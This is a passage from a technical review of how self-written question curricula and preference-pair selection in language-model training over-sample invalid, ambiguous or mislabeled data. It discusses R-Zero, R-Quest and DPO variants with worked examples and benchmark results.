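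Random marks remain a problem because the formula counts lucky rises in the pass rate but discards falls. Suppose a checker marks at random and passes 7 of 16 attempts at a question before the short run and 9 of 16 after it. The question's sampling weight would be 0.45, compared with 0.71 for a question on which the model really improved from 20 to 60 percent. Raising the score to the power 0.3 narrows the gap between the two weights. Because the weights are fixed before the main training begins, the scheduler would over-sample the randomly marked question for the whole run unless another rule corrected it.

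## Audits of curricula in which a model writes its own questions

A scheduler that selects from a fixed pool can over-sample only the noise already in it. Some recent systems instead train one model to write questions for another, so they can produce new bad questions in every round. They also have no answer key, so they must produce the answers themselves. Researchers have since counted the flawed questions in the training data from several of these systems.

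### The R-Zero loop

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of the same language model, a questioner and a solver. Each round has five steps:

- The questioner writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
- The system takes the most common answer as the pseudo-label and computes s, the share of the ten answers that match it.
- GRPO trains the questioner with a reward of 1 − 2|s − 1/2|, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the batch.
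- The questioner writes 8,000 new questions, and a filter keeps those with intermediate agreement.
- GRPO trains the solver on these questions, with a reward for each answer that matches the pseudo-label.

The original paper describes keeping questions for which three to seven of the solver's ten answers match, while a later audit of the system gives the range as 0.3 to 0.8. Like the learnability score, the questioner's reward is highest when s, the share of matching answers, is one half. But s measures whether the solver's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct, so the reward is the same whatever causes the disagreement.

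Suppose the questioner writes, "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20. What is its area?" The question has no single right answer, because it doesn't give the sides. Five rollouts assume a square and answer 25, four assume sides of 4 and 6 and answer 24, and one assumes sides of 3 and 7 and answers 21. Then s is 0.5 and the questioner gets the maximum reward of 1. A sound question that the solver gets right nine times out of ten would get a reward of only 0.2. The rectangle question also passes the filter, so the solver is rewarded for answering 25, which trains it to assume something the question doesn't state.

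Huang and colleagues expected the filter to remove such questions, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or ill-posed. This works if the answers scatter widely, but many flawed questions have only two or three plausible readings. If each of ten rollouts gives one of two answers with equal probability, the more common answer appears in 62 percent of them on average. The questioner's average reward is 0.75, and a filter that keeps questions with agreement between 0.3 and 0.8 lets the question through about 98 percent of the time.

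Once the solver answers 25 every time, the questioner gets no reward for the rectangle question, but it can then write another question that leaves out a different fact.

### Counting the invalid questions

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) audited R-Zero on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two of R-Zero's developers, including its first author, took part. The team drew 200 unfiltered questions at random from each of five rounds and asked the language model GPT-5.6-Sol whether each was valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, only 27.6 percent were valid.

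In round five, invalid questions made up 60.5 percent of the pool and 72.4 percent of the training data, an over-sampling factor of about 1.2. This factor looks small partly because invalid questions were already the majority of the pool. An invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass the filter, probably in part because the solver answers many valid questions consistently and the filter discards them as too easy.

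The larger change happened before the filter, where the invalid share of the pool rose from 23.5 to 60.5 percent. The reward for disagreement probably contributed, but these counts alone don't distinguish its effect from a general decline in the questioner's writing.

Li and colleagues also sorted 1,317 invalid questions from the five rounds of training data by type. About 29 percent contained a contradiction, 27 percent had no solution, 24 percent were ambiguous and 14 percent lacked necessary information. Most of the rest were badly formed.

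These results depend on the judgment of one language model. Its instructions for labelling the training data were strict, and questions that were open-ended or hard for it to judge reliably counted as invalid. If it wrongly rejected the same fraction of valid questions in every round, the true percentages would be higher but the proportional fall would be the same. It would be a bigger problem if the model wrongly rejected valid questions more often when they were harder. The questions may become harder from round to round, and the filter removes easy ones, so such errors would exaggerate both the decline and the over-sampling. Having human mathematicians check a sample of questions would help to measure these errors.

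### Training on repaired questions

To test whether the invalid questions did harm, Li and colleagues prepared two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The first version also contained 507 invalid questions. The second contained repaired versions of those 507, which GPT-5.6-Sol had written to keep the subject and change the difficulty as little as possible. The team trained the same base model on each version and tested it on seven mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 46.5 with the invalid questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones.

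The untrained model scored 46.2, so training on the set with invalid questions produced almost no net gain. The result also supports the judge's flags, since repairing the flagged questions clearly improved the score after training. But a repair by a much stronger model may improve a question in other ways, such as by clarifying its wording or making its pseudo-label more reliable.

The experiment cut the share of invalid questions from about 40 percent to nearly zero, a much larger change than the filter made. If the harm is proportional to that share, the 12 percentage points the filter added in round five would lower benchmark scores by about one point. The harm could be greater when most questions are already invalid.

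The filter may still be worth having. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 and the general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7. They attributed the drop to ambiguous and ill-posed questions that the filter would have caught. The audit makes this explanation doubtful, at least for later rounds, but the filter also discards questions that the solver always answers the same way, which provide no gradient. A selection rule can favour bad data and still be better than no rule, as in the maze where prioritised replay over-sampled noise but beat uniform replay.

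### Ten rounds of training

Over ten rounds, R-Zero's score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and then dropped to 34.6, nearly 12 points below the untrained model. Huang and colleagues had already seen a decline in shorter runs, and the decline started later for larger models.

Invalid questions can't explain the whole decline. In round ten, 49 percent of the questions in the pool were valid, a larger share than in round five. But the solver's majority answer, which served as the pseudo-label, was correct on only 2 percent of these valid questions, counting missing and unresolved answers as wrong.

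In the original R-Zero paper, Huang and colleagues compared pseudo-labels on 200 questions per round with answers from GPT-4o, which they treated as a perfect annotator. Agreement fell from 79 percent in the first round to 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. This test can't detect an invalid question if both models make the same assumption when answering it.

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, checked pseudo-labels against reference answers that people had verified and corrected, and found a similar fall. In a system without their improvements, pseudo-label accuracy fell from 83 percent in round one to 65 percent in round five. In both studies the questions also changed between rounds, so harder questions probably explain part of the fall.

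A wrong pseudo-label, unlike a wrong answer key in a fixed data set, comes from the model's own mistakes. Training on a common wrong answer makes the model give that answer more often, so it is more likely to become the next pseudo-label.

### Checking validity before difficulty

Li and colleagues' fix, R-Quest, checks that a question is valid before rewarding its difficulty. They first train the solver on about 1,900 labelled questions to answer the valid ones and return "INVALID" for the rest. The solver loses half a point for rejecting a valid question, which discourages it from rejecting everything.

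During self-play, the solver examines each new question nine times. If u is the share of these attempts that return "INVALID", then

reward = 1/2 − u, if u is greater than 1/2

reward = novelty × min(s, 1 − s), otherwise

Novelty is 0 if the question repeats a type already in the batch, and 1 otherwise. If the rectangle question is rejected in seven of nine attempts, the questioner's reward is −0.28. The reward is 0.5 for a valid, novel question whose answers are evenly divided.

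R-Quest's mathematics score peaked at 51.9 in round ten, and its score in every round beat R-Zero's best. From round four onwards, GPT-5.6-Sol judged 94.5 to 97.5 percent of R-Quest's new questions valid. GPT-5.6-Sol also supplied the labels used to train the solver to recognise validity, so these percentages partly measure how well R-Quest learned its judge's standards and are less independent evidence than the benchmark scores.

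R-Quest still has a difficulty reward that peaks at one half and a filter that keeps questions with agreement from 0.3 to 0.8. A target of one half can therefore work if the system has another way to reject bad questions.

*RISE* (Xu, Miao et al., 2026) describes the same problem in models that write questions about images. Without a check, the questioner wrote more and more "pseudo-difficult" questions, which divide the solver's answers because the image lacks the information needed. For example, the solver might have to guess the age of someone whose face is hidden. RISE has the current solver judge whether each question is valid and whether the majority answer is acceptable. After 60 training steps, average accuracy on seven benchmarks had risen from 48.2 to 52.3 percent for one model and from 53.4 to 57.4 percent for another.

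RISE adds a validity bonus to the difficulty reward, while R-Quest withholds the difficulty reward from questions that fail its validity check. The questioner in RISE can therefore still get some reward for an invalid question, although a later filter should keep that question out of the solver's training data. Both systems use the solver to check validity, so they can miss flaws the solver doesn't detect.

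DiagEvo, a system by Wei and colleagues, uses a simpler test. It keeps a question only if agreement is intermediate and the leading answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the second. The rectangle question fails because its ratio is 5 to 4, or 1.25. If one vote moved from the answer 24 to the answer 21, the ratio would be 5 to 3, or about 1.67, and the question would pass. The test also removes sound questions when the right answer and a common mistake get similar numbers of votes.

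Adding this test raised DiagEvo's mathematics average by 1.4 points. Accuracy on a shared set of 200 fifth-round questions rose from 72 to 75 percent, a difference of six questions. Another part of DiagEvo records the causes of the solver's mistakes so that the questioner can write new questions about them, and it had raised this accuracy from 65 to 72 percent. DiagEvo still declined slightly, from 72.3 percent in its fifth round to 71.4 percent in its seventh.

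### Whether one half is the right target

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) conclude that R-Zero's gains probably came from components other than its reward for questions with evenly divided answers. They tested this kind of reward in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, where a model writes programming tasks and running the code provides the right answer. When they replaced the task writer's usual reward with one that peaks at a 50 percent solve rate, final validation accuracy fell by 2 percent. Ambiguous questions are unlikely to explain the drop, because the system checks its tasks by running code. However, the study tested only one system at two model sizes.

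Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about the target in *OpenSIR*. In their system, one model acts as both teacher and student, starting from the single question "What is 1+1?". The reward for difficulty peaks when 70 percent of the student's answers agree, and it is zero below 50 percent or above 90 percent. The researchers also trained versions with a minimum below 50 percent, which lowered the peak too. GPT-5 then answered 300 questions from each version. The untrained model's average mathematics score was 25.6.

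| Agreement that earns a reward | Peak of the reward | Pseudo-labels matching GPT-5's majority answer | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 70% | 70.8% | 29.6 |
| 30% to 90% | 60% | 52.3% | 27.8 |
| 10% to 90% | 50% | 42.3% | 26.0 |

The version with its peak at one half, as in R-Zero, had the least reliable answers and gained almost nothing from training. Its questions were only moderately harder than those from the version with the highest target. GPT-5 solved 78 percent of them, compared with 90 percent for the other version.

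Raising the target is only a partial defence. If each of ten attempts is equally likely to follow either of two readings, a question would still earn 0.53 on average under the 70 percent target, compared with 0.75 under R-Zero's reward. If seven of the ten attempts assume that the rectangle is a square, the question earns the maximum reward under the 70 percent target.

### Curricula that stayed healthy

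The share of valid questions rose during training in OpenSIR and fell in R-Zero. Human annotators judged fewer than half of 50 sampled OpenSIR questions valid at the start and 47 of 50 valid after 200 steps. The 70.8 percent in the table is lower because it is the share of pseudo-labels that are correct, and a solver can get a valid question wrong.

The higher target probably helped, but OpenSIR also differs from R-Zero in using one model for both roles, starting from models that have already had instruction or reasoning training, and rewarding questions that differ from all earlier ones. When Kwan and colleagues froze the teacher instead of training it, the mathematics score dropped from 29.6 to 25.9 and question difficulty varied much more.

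Another approach is to take the questions from people and let the model supply only the answers. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,000 easy mathematics problems with known answers, then gave it 18,000 harder problems without answers. They trained it first on the problems where all its attempts agreed or where it could resolve a small disagreement, and left the most uncertain ones for later rounds. The model's pseudo-labels (its own answers, used as training targets) improved, and the average mathematics score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 37.1 to 40.3 over three rounds. This rule is nearly the opposite of R-Zero's, because it starts with the questions on which the model's answers agree most.

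Some systems get the right answer from outside the solver. *Absolute Zero* (2025) introduced the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which gets it by running code. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes SPICE, which writes questions about documents and takes the answers from the text. The rectangle question would fail such a check if the document never gave the area.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) treats the majority answer as correct when checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) rewards the questioner when the solver scores badly, which could encourage impossible requests. It also penalizes moving too far from the original model, partly to prevent meaningless prompts. This penalty should discourage gibberish, but it could still allow fluent questions that omit a condition needed to answer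 them.

Questions with reliable answers aren't always useful for training. In Kwan and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, which already reasoned well, training lowered the average mathematics score from 73.8 to 71.8 with Absolute Zero and to 71.1 with R-Zero.

### Repetition as a separate cause of collapse

Li and colleagues also found that R-Zero's questioner kept writing versions of the same few exercises. The five most common types made up 17 percent of the solver's training questions in round one and 69 percent in round five. This repetition gives the solver less practice on everything else, but it is not a noisy-TV failure, because a repeated exercise may still be valid.

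R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares the wording of questions, so it can miss repeated exercises that are worded differently. The system groups similar questions into clusters and subtracts each cluster's share of the batch from the reward for its questions. In round five, it split the most common exercise type into 22 clusters. If a type fills 22 percent of a batch, the penalty is 0.22 when all its questions share a cluster, but only 0.01 when they are spread evenly over 22. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies the same weakness and adds that a penalty within each batch lets the questioner return to old exercises in later rounds.

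R-Quest uses a frozen copy of the base model to compare each question with eight others from the batch, and rejects the question if any of them is of the same type. A question passes 43 percent of the time if its type makes up 10 percent of the batch, and 6 percent of the time if its type makes up 30 percent. Comparing each question with 16 others reduced repetition further but lowered the mathematics scores, perhaps because the stricter filter rejected harder versions of familiar exercises.

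Li and colleagues also removed each check in turn. R-Quest's performance declined mildly in later rounds without the novelty check, but stayed above the untrained model's. It collapsed without the validity check. This suggests that invalid questions did more long-term damage than repetitive ones in this system, although the two faults may reinforce each other, since a template that reliably divides the solver's answers, such as a rectangle problem with a different perimeter each time, can earn reward whenever it is repeated.

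Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a warning signal for when a self-written curriculum runs out of new material. They fit a small language model to one round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder the next round's text is to predict. In a 15-round run of R-Zero, this measure fell to zero in round three. Accuracy peaked in round four and began to decline in round nine. Reward variance and three other common signals gave no clear warning.

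The measure equals the KL divergence between two rounds' text distributions plus the change in entropy, so more random text raises it. The method stops training when this measure stays low for two rounds. It also gives more weight to questions and answers that the small model predicts poorly, which brings back the original problem with prediction error.

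## Ambiguous and mislabeled preference pairs

Unlike a mathematics question, which has a correct answer even when the stored key is wrong, a preference pair may have no correct label. The label records which of two responses one person or model preferred, and another judge might have chosen differently. A scheduler that selects preference pairs may therefore favour ambiguous pairs as well as mislabeled ones.

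### How much of the data is in doubt

Several people judged each pair of responses in the MultiPref data set. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts the 10,461 pairs by how much the annotators agreed. The annotators were unanimous on 42 percent of the pairs and divided on 46 percent, and a majority called the remaining 12 percent ties. The truly ambiguous share is probably below the 58 percent in the last two groups, since some of the divided pairs will have had a clear majority.

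Many developers use labels from a language model instead. UltraFeedback, one of the most common data sets, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which GPT-4 scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that each pair consists of the top-scoring response as the winner and a random pick from the other three as the loser. If the loser is the runner-up, the two responses may be almost equally good.

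A separate reward model disagreed with the labels on 22.9 percent of the 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs that Cho and colleagues checked. That figure is not the labels' error rate, because the reward model also makes mistakes. If the labels and the reward model were wrong independently and equally often, an error rate of 13 percent each would produce the same figure. A data set with no wrong labels would also produce it if 46 percent of the pairs were toss-ups. The comparison would not reveal mistakes that the labels and the reward model share.

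The judges that evaluate trained models also disagree. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, found that a reward model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69 percent of 512 prompts. Small differences between the win rates below therefore mean little unless they recur across data sets or judges.

Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement over preference pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) traced most disagreement among human annotators to unclear prompts and differing tastes in style. Cho and colleagues also attribute disagreement to the biases of model judges and to superficial cues such as length and confident wording.

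### Selecting from a pool of 1,000 pairs

Suppose a pool contains 700 clear pairs, 200 ambiguous pairs and 100 mislabeled pairs. The margin is the reward for the recorded winner minus the reward for the recorded loser. An early model has a margin of zero on every pair, so its DPO loss is 0.69 on each. A better model that has not trained on these pairs has margins of 2, 0 and −2 on the clear, ambiguous and mislabeled pairs, so its losses are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 respectively.

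The table shows which 200 pairs a scheduler would select under different rules. The progress rules compare the early model with the better one, and the other rules use only the better model.

| Selection rule | Clear | Ambiguous | Mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 140 | 40 | 20 |
| Highest loss, or smallest signed margin | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Smallest absolute margin | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Largest fall in loss (signed progress) | 200 | 0 | 0 |
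| Largest change in loss (absolute progress) | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Selecting pairs by highest loss or by smallest signed margin gives the same result, because the DPO loss depends only on the margin and falls as it grows. Selecting by the learnability score p(1−p), where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded winner, works like selecting by absolute margin. The score is 0.25 on ambiguous pairs and about 0.10 on the other two kinds.

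Signed progress works well here because the loss falls by 0.57 on clear pairs, stays the same on ambiguous ones and rises by 1.43 on mislabeled ones. Absolute progress measures only the size of the change, so it ranks mislabeled pairs first. The loss on these pairs rises because the model has become better at the task, but the scheduler treats this rise as forgetting. A scheduler that sampled in proportion to absolute progress would draw mislabeled pairs 27 percent of the time, although they make up 10 percent of the pool.

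Real models are rarely neutral about an ambiguous pair. If the better model prefers one response by a margin of 1, its loss is 0.31 when the label agrees with that preference and 1.31 when it disagrees. Signed progress is then 0.38 or −0.62, respectively. The scheduler would favour ambiguous pairs whose random labels matched the model's existing preference, which could strengthen that preference without any new evidence.

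### Several passes over the same pairs

These rankings change once the model trains on the pool itself. Suppose that after several epochs (full passes through the data) the better model has memorised every label and its loss is 0.05 on each of the 1,000 pairs. The loss has fallen by 0.08 on clear pairs, 0.64 on ambiguous pairs and 2.08 on mislabeled pairs. Signed progress now ranks the mislabeled pairs first and the clear pairs last. A scheduler that sampled in proportion to signed progress would draw mislabeled pairs 53 percent of the time and ambiguous pairs 33 percent.

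Zhang and colleagues split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by how much training on each pair should help on a separate validation set, then continued DPO training on each third. On the least helpful third, the training loss fell as usual, but the loss on test pairs rose and the model came to prefer the wrong response on average. A scheduler that measured progress by training loss would have counted the falling loss as learning.

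Training for a second epoch can reduce accuracy. Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO, and its accuracy on held-out labels was 71.2 percent after one epoch and 68.4 percent after two. Three variants of DPO also lost accuracy in the second epoch, although two of them produced responses that a reward model scored higher. Memorised labels are a likely cause, but the researchers did not record which pairs the models had memorised.

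### Selecting the hardest pairs

Several research groups have proposed conflicting rules for choosing preference pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends the hardest pairs. A model that has already had preference training computes the margin on every pair, and the developer trains another model on the 10 percent with the smallest margins.

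Their argument starts from the gradient of the DPO loss, which is proportional to 1/(1 + e^margin) if the other factors stay fixed. This weight is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.12 at a margin of 2, so among pairs with a positive margin, those near zero give the strongest training signal. The model is also least certain about these pairs. As with the gradient norm in general, a strong signal on an ambiguous pair is not evidence that the model can learn from it.

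Qi and colleagues call negative margins undesirable, but they specify in a footnote that they rank pairs by the signed margin, not its absolute value. Their rule therefore first selects the pairs in which the selecting model scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. In the pool of 1,000, the selected 10 percent would be exactly the 100 mislabeled pairs.

However, the rule helped in their experiments, which used a collection of human preferences (SHP) and three data sets with synthetic labels. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model beat the standard answers in AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, after a correction for length. Before preference training, the model won 2.6 percent of the time.

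| Data set | Smallest margins, 10% | Random, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The advantage over random selection is only about one point, but it appears in all four data sets. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models instead, the selected pairs again beat random ones overall in all four data sets, though the full data did better than the selected pairs in three of them. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions dropped from 84 percent with all the pairs to 61 percent with the selected tenth. A random tenth gave 63 percent, so most of that loss came from using less data.

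A rule that prefers contradicted labels can improve a model, perhaps because the selecting model is wrong and the labels are right. The DPO model that Chittepu and colleagues trained disagreed with 29 percent of held-out UltraFeedback labels. If the selecting model disagreed about as often, it contradicted the label of every pair in its hardest tenth. Training on those pairs beat random selection, which would have been unlikely if most of the labels had been wrong.

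One result suggests that wrong or arbitrary labels are concentrated among the very hardest pairs. On SHP, a reward model trained on the hardest 5 percent of pairs scored 62.8 percent, compared with 70.6 percent for the hardest 10 percent. A shortage of data is not an obvious explanation, because 5 percent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, while about 7,700 selected Skywork pairs were enough to reach 75.9 percent. The study did not train a model on a random 5 percent of SHP, which would have helped settle the question.

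Qi and colleagues analysed the length of the selected responses and how much the selected pairs overlapped with those chosen by other methods. They did not count how many of the selected pairs were ambiguous or mislabeled.

### Avoiding the hardest pairs

Chengqian Gao and colleagues (2025) give the opposite advice in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They argue that pairs too difficult for a model's capacity worsen its alignment and that developers should filter them out. These include sound pairs that a larger model could learn from, so the argument does not depend on wrong labels.

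Qi and colleagues compared their own rule with a version of this method. As they describe it, the method favours pairs with a large margin and low uncertainty in the reward model. When it selected 10 percent of the data, it did worse than their rule on all four data sets and no better than random selection on three. Keeping only a tenth of the data is a harsh test for a filter meant to remove only the worst pairs, because the clearest tenth contains mostly what the model has already learned.

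Zhang and colleagues recommend training on pairs with mid-range influence scores. A pair's influence score is the dot product of its gradient and the average gradient over a validation set. A positive score means a training step on the pair should also reduce the validation loss. Among the three groups of 5,000 pairs, the middle group gave the steadiest improvement. With the highest-scoring group, the test loss fell at first and then rose, which they interpret as overfitting to a narrow set of pairs.

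Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours on a model with a billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that took five minutes. One is in effect reducible loss, with a copy of the model trained on the validation set as the reference, and the other is the current model's margin. Mindermann and colleagues' method trains on the examples with the highest reducible loss, whereas Zhang and colleagues keep only pairs in the middle range of both scores. In the pool of 1,000, suppose the early model is the current one and the better model is the reference. Keeping the middle 80 percent by reducible loss would remove all 100 mislabeled pairs and 100 clear ones. All 200 ambiguous pairs would stay, so their share would rise from 20 to 25 percent.

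The next table gives each model's AlpacaEval win rate against its own starting version after DPO training on UltraFeedback. The selection kept 64 percent of the pairs for the two larger models and 56 percent for Pythia-410M. The other filters kept the same number of pairs.

| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Filtered by an outside reward model | Middle range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.4 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
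| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.9 | 64.1 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 73.5 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

For the two 8-billion-parameter models, most of the benefit came from the reducible-loss filter. On the UltraFeedback test prompts, Llama won 77.6 percent of comparisons after training on the full dataset, 82.4 percent with the reducible-loss filter alone and 76.9 percent with the margin filter alone. The margin also becomes less informative as the model memorises its data. In a smaller Llama model, the correlation between margin and influence fell from 0.67 early in training to 0.06 after five epochs.

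A Llama model trained only on the rejected pairs still beat its starting version 61 percent of the time on AlpacaEval. Those pairs were therefore less useful than the selected ones, but most were probably not mislabeled. Zhang and colleagues describe the low-influence pairs as likely to be noisy or ambiguous, but they did not check the labels of individual pairs.

They tested a noisy validation set by randomly reversing up to 40 percent of its labels. Llama's win rate on UltraFeedback prompts dropped from 84.0 to 79.0 percent, which was still better than training on all the pairs. However, random reversals are the easy case, and this test does not cover a bias shared by the training and validation labels. Such a bias is possible here because both sets of labels came from the same GPT-4 scores.

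The two studies may conflict partly because they used different kinds of models to select pairs. Qi and colleagues used a separate model with extensive preference training, so a pair that was hard for it might still have been instructive for the model they trained. Zhang and colleagues scored pairs with the model being trained and concluded that a pair's value depends on the model. Qi and colleagues believe that the ranking of pairs is nearly the same for all models, because selecting with three different models led to similar final scores. But different subsets could also have produced similar scores, so comparing the selected pairs directly would be a better test.

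### Choosing pairs before anyone has labelled them

In active learning, the scheduler chooses which pairs to send to annotators. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (William Muldrew and colleagues, 2024) and *Active Reward Modeling* (Yunyi Shen and colleagues, 2025) apply this method to preference training. The pairs have no recorded labels when the scheduler chooses, so it can't select mislabeled pairs because of their high loss, and ambiguous pairs are the greater danger.

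The simplest rule selects the pairs where the model's preference is closest to even. In the pool of 1,000, it would use its whole budget of 200 labels on ambiguous pairs, and the answers would be random. A rule based on expected information gain would skip these pairs, unless its reward models disagreed about them because each had learned a different accidental preference.

An active learner can also request more labels for the same pair, which a scheduler working from stored labels cannot. Three annotators will all agree 25 percent of the time on a pair that divides people evenly, and 73 percent of the time on a pair where nine in ten people prefer the same response. Asking three people about every pair would cover only a third as many pairs for the same money. It is cheaper to request extra labels only for pairs the scheduler selects for more training, since ambiguous pairs do the most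 damage there.

### Weak preferences and misleading accuracy

Chittepu and colleagues show what can happen when a model pays more attention to weak preferences. Their method takes two preference pairs and a label that says which preference is stronger. The model then learns to give the stronger pair a larger margin than the weaker one:

loss = −log σ(margin of the stronger pair − margin of the weaker pair)

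where σ is the logistic function. The weaker pair's margin serves as a fixed threshold, limited to between 0 and 10, so only the stronger pair produces a gradient.

They built the comparisons in two ways. In iterative sampling, every pair appears equally often as the stronger one, each time against a weaker pair. Random sampling matches pairs at random, so strong preferences win more comparisons and get more training. By a short calculation, the weakest tenth of the pairs supplies 1 percent of the training gradients under random sampling, and the strongest tenth supplies 19 percent. Under iterative sampling, each tenth supplies 10 percent.

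On UltraFeedback, preference strength came from the difference between the two responses' scores, so weak preferences are a rough stand-in for ambiguous pairs. With Llama-3.2-3B, iterative sampling gave 80.0 percent accuracy on held-out labels, compared with 71.1 percent for random sampling. But the model trained with iterative sampling wrote worse responses, beating ordinary DPO in 57.8 percent of comparisons, compared with 62.4 percent for the one trained with random sampling. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

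A scheduler that measures progress on held-out labels would have selected iterative sampling, because accuracy on labels from the same source was almost nine points higher with that method. The difference in response quality was smaller when data were scarce. With 7,500 preference pairs, the win rates were 68 percent for iterative sampling and 71 percent for random sampling. With twice as many comparisons per pair, both reached 77 percent.

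Chittepu and colleagues also reversed some of the labels at random. The labels mark which of two preferences is stronger, not which response is better, so the test does not cover ordinary mislabeled pairs. When they reversed half the labels, which removes all information about strength, the win rates of both versions fell, but the accuracy of the iterative version rose slightly. They conclude that its high accuracy may come mainly from the way it samples pairs.

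The test is hard to interpret because reversing a label also changes which pair the model trains on. If the weaker partners in iterative sampling are random draws, reversing half the labels raises the weakest tenth's share of the training from 10 to about 21 percent. The fall in win rate could therefore come partly from extra training on weak preferences. Equal representation alone does not explain the high accuracy, because random sampling with half its labels reversed also trains on all pairs equally, and its accuracy fell slightly.

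In a gentler test, reversals were more likely when the two preferences were similar in strength, as they might be with an uncertain annotator. Accuracy and win rates held steady or rose a little. This suggests that mistakes about which of two similar preferences is stronger do little harm, but it doesn't show what happens when a scheduler selects wrong labels.

### Learning progress on preference data

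These studies select preference pairs by margin, influence or reducible loss, mostly before the main training run. None of them ran a scheduler that measures true learning progress on the pairs. The closest system covered here is the batch scheduler of Huang, Ban and colleagues, which receives part of its reward when the DPO loss falls from one batch to the next.

That reward has its own weakness, because consecutive batches contain different pairs. If one batch consists of mislabeled pairs with a loss of 2.13 and the next of clear pairs with a loss of 0.13, the loss falls by 2.00 even if the model has learned nothing. A proper measurement would compare the model's loss on the same held-out pairs before and after a stretch of training.

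A fairly simple experiment would answer the question. A researcher could take pairs on which many annotators agree, reverse some of the labels, and add pairs on which annotators are known to disagree. They could then compare schedulers against uniform sampling on both this pool and a clean one. MultiPref already has the agreement data needed to select the ambiguous pairs.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

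Instead of choosing pairs more carefully, developers can change what the model learns from each one. Label-smoothed DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that a fraction ε of all labels are wrong:

loss = (1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label + ε × loss on the reversed label

With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 90 percent, or a margin of about 2.2. A larger margin raises the loss, which limits memorisation. However, smoothing subtracts the same amount from the push on every pair. In the pool of 1,000, the push drops from 0.12 to 0.02 on a clear pair and from 0.88 to 0.78 on a mislabeled one, so mislabeled pairs keep most of their effect on training.

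Robust DPO, from Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), subtracts the second term instead and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. This loss equals, on average over random label reversals, the DPO loss on the correct labels. The equality holds only if ε is correct and the reversals are random, so it does not cover the errors of biased annotators.

Both losses treat every pair as equally suspect. Cho and colleagues try to judge pairs individually. Their method, PLC-DPO, divides each pair among three cases: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the pair is a tie. It works as follows:

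- The model trains with ordinary DPO for the first 7 percent of the run.
- For each pair, the method takes the model's current margin, subtracts a running average over recent pairs and divides by their standard deviation. Call the result z.
- A high z counts as evidence that the label is right and a low z that it is reversed. A z near zero counts as evidence of a tie.
- The pair's loss becomes a weighted mixture. The "right" part raises the margin, the "reversed" part lowers it, and the "tie" part pulls it towards zero. If no case stands out, the loss stays close to ordinary DPO.

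To test this, they reversed some of the labels in two data sets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, and trained Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows average win rates on three benchmarks against a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same corrupted data, so 50 means no improvement. ROPO combines a noise-aware loss with repeated filtering. RE-PO weighs the recorded label against the reversed one but does not allow for ties.

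| Method | Nectar, clean | Nectar, 30% reversed | ORPO-mix, clean | ORPO-mix, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | 46.0 | 55.1 | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 68.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 69.5 |

When many labels were reversed, PLC-DPO and ROPO performed similarly, and both were far better than ordinary DPO. On clean Nectar, ROPO did badly while PLC-DPO matched ordinary DPO, so PLC-DPO is the safer choice when the amount of noise is unknown. On UltraFeedback without added noise, label smoothing won only 47 to 49 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO across three models.

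The judge in most of these comparisons was the reward model whose scores contradicted 22.9 percent of UltraFeedback's labels. PLC-DPO tends to reverse the labels that this model's scores contradict, so the comparisons may be biased in its favour. When Cho and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO 56.75 percent of the time and ROPO beat ordinary DPO 56.5 percent.

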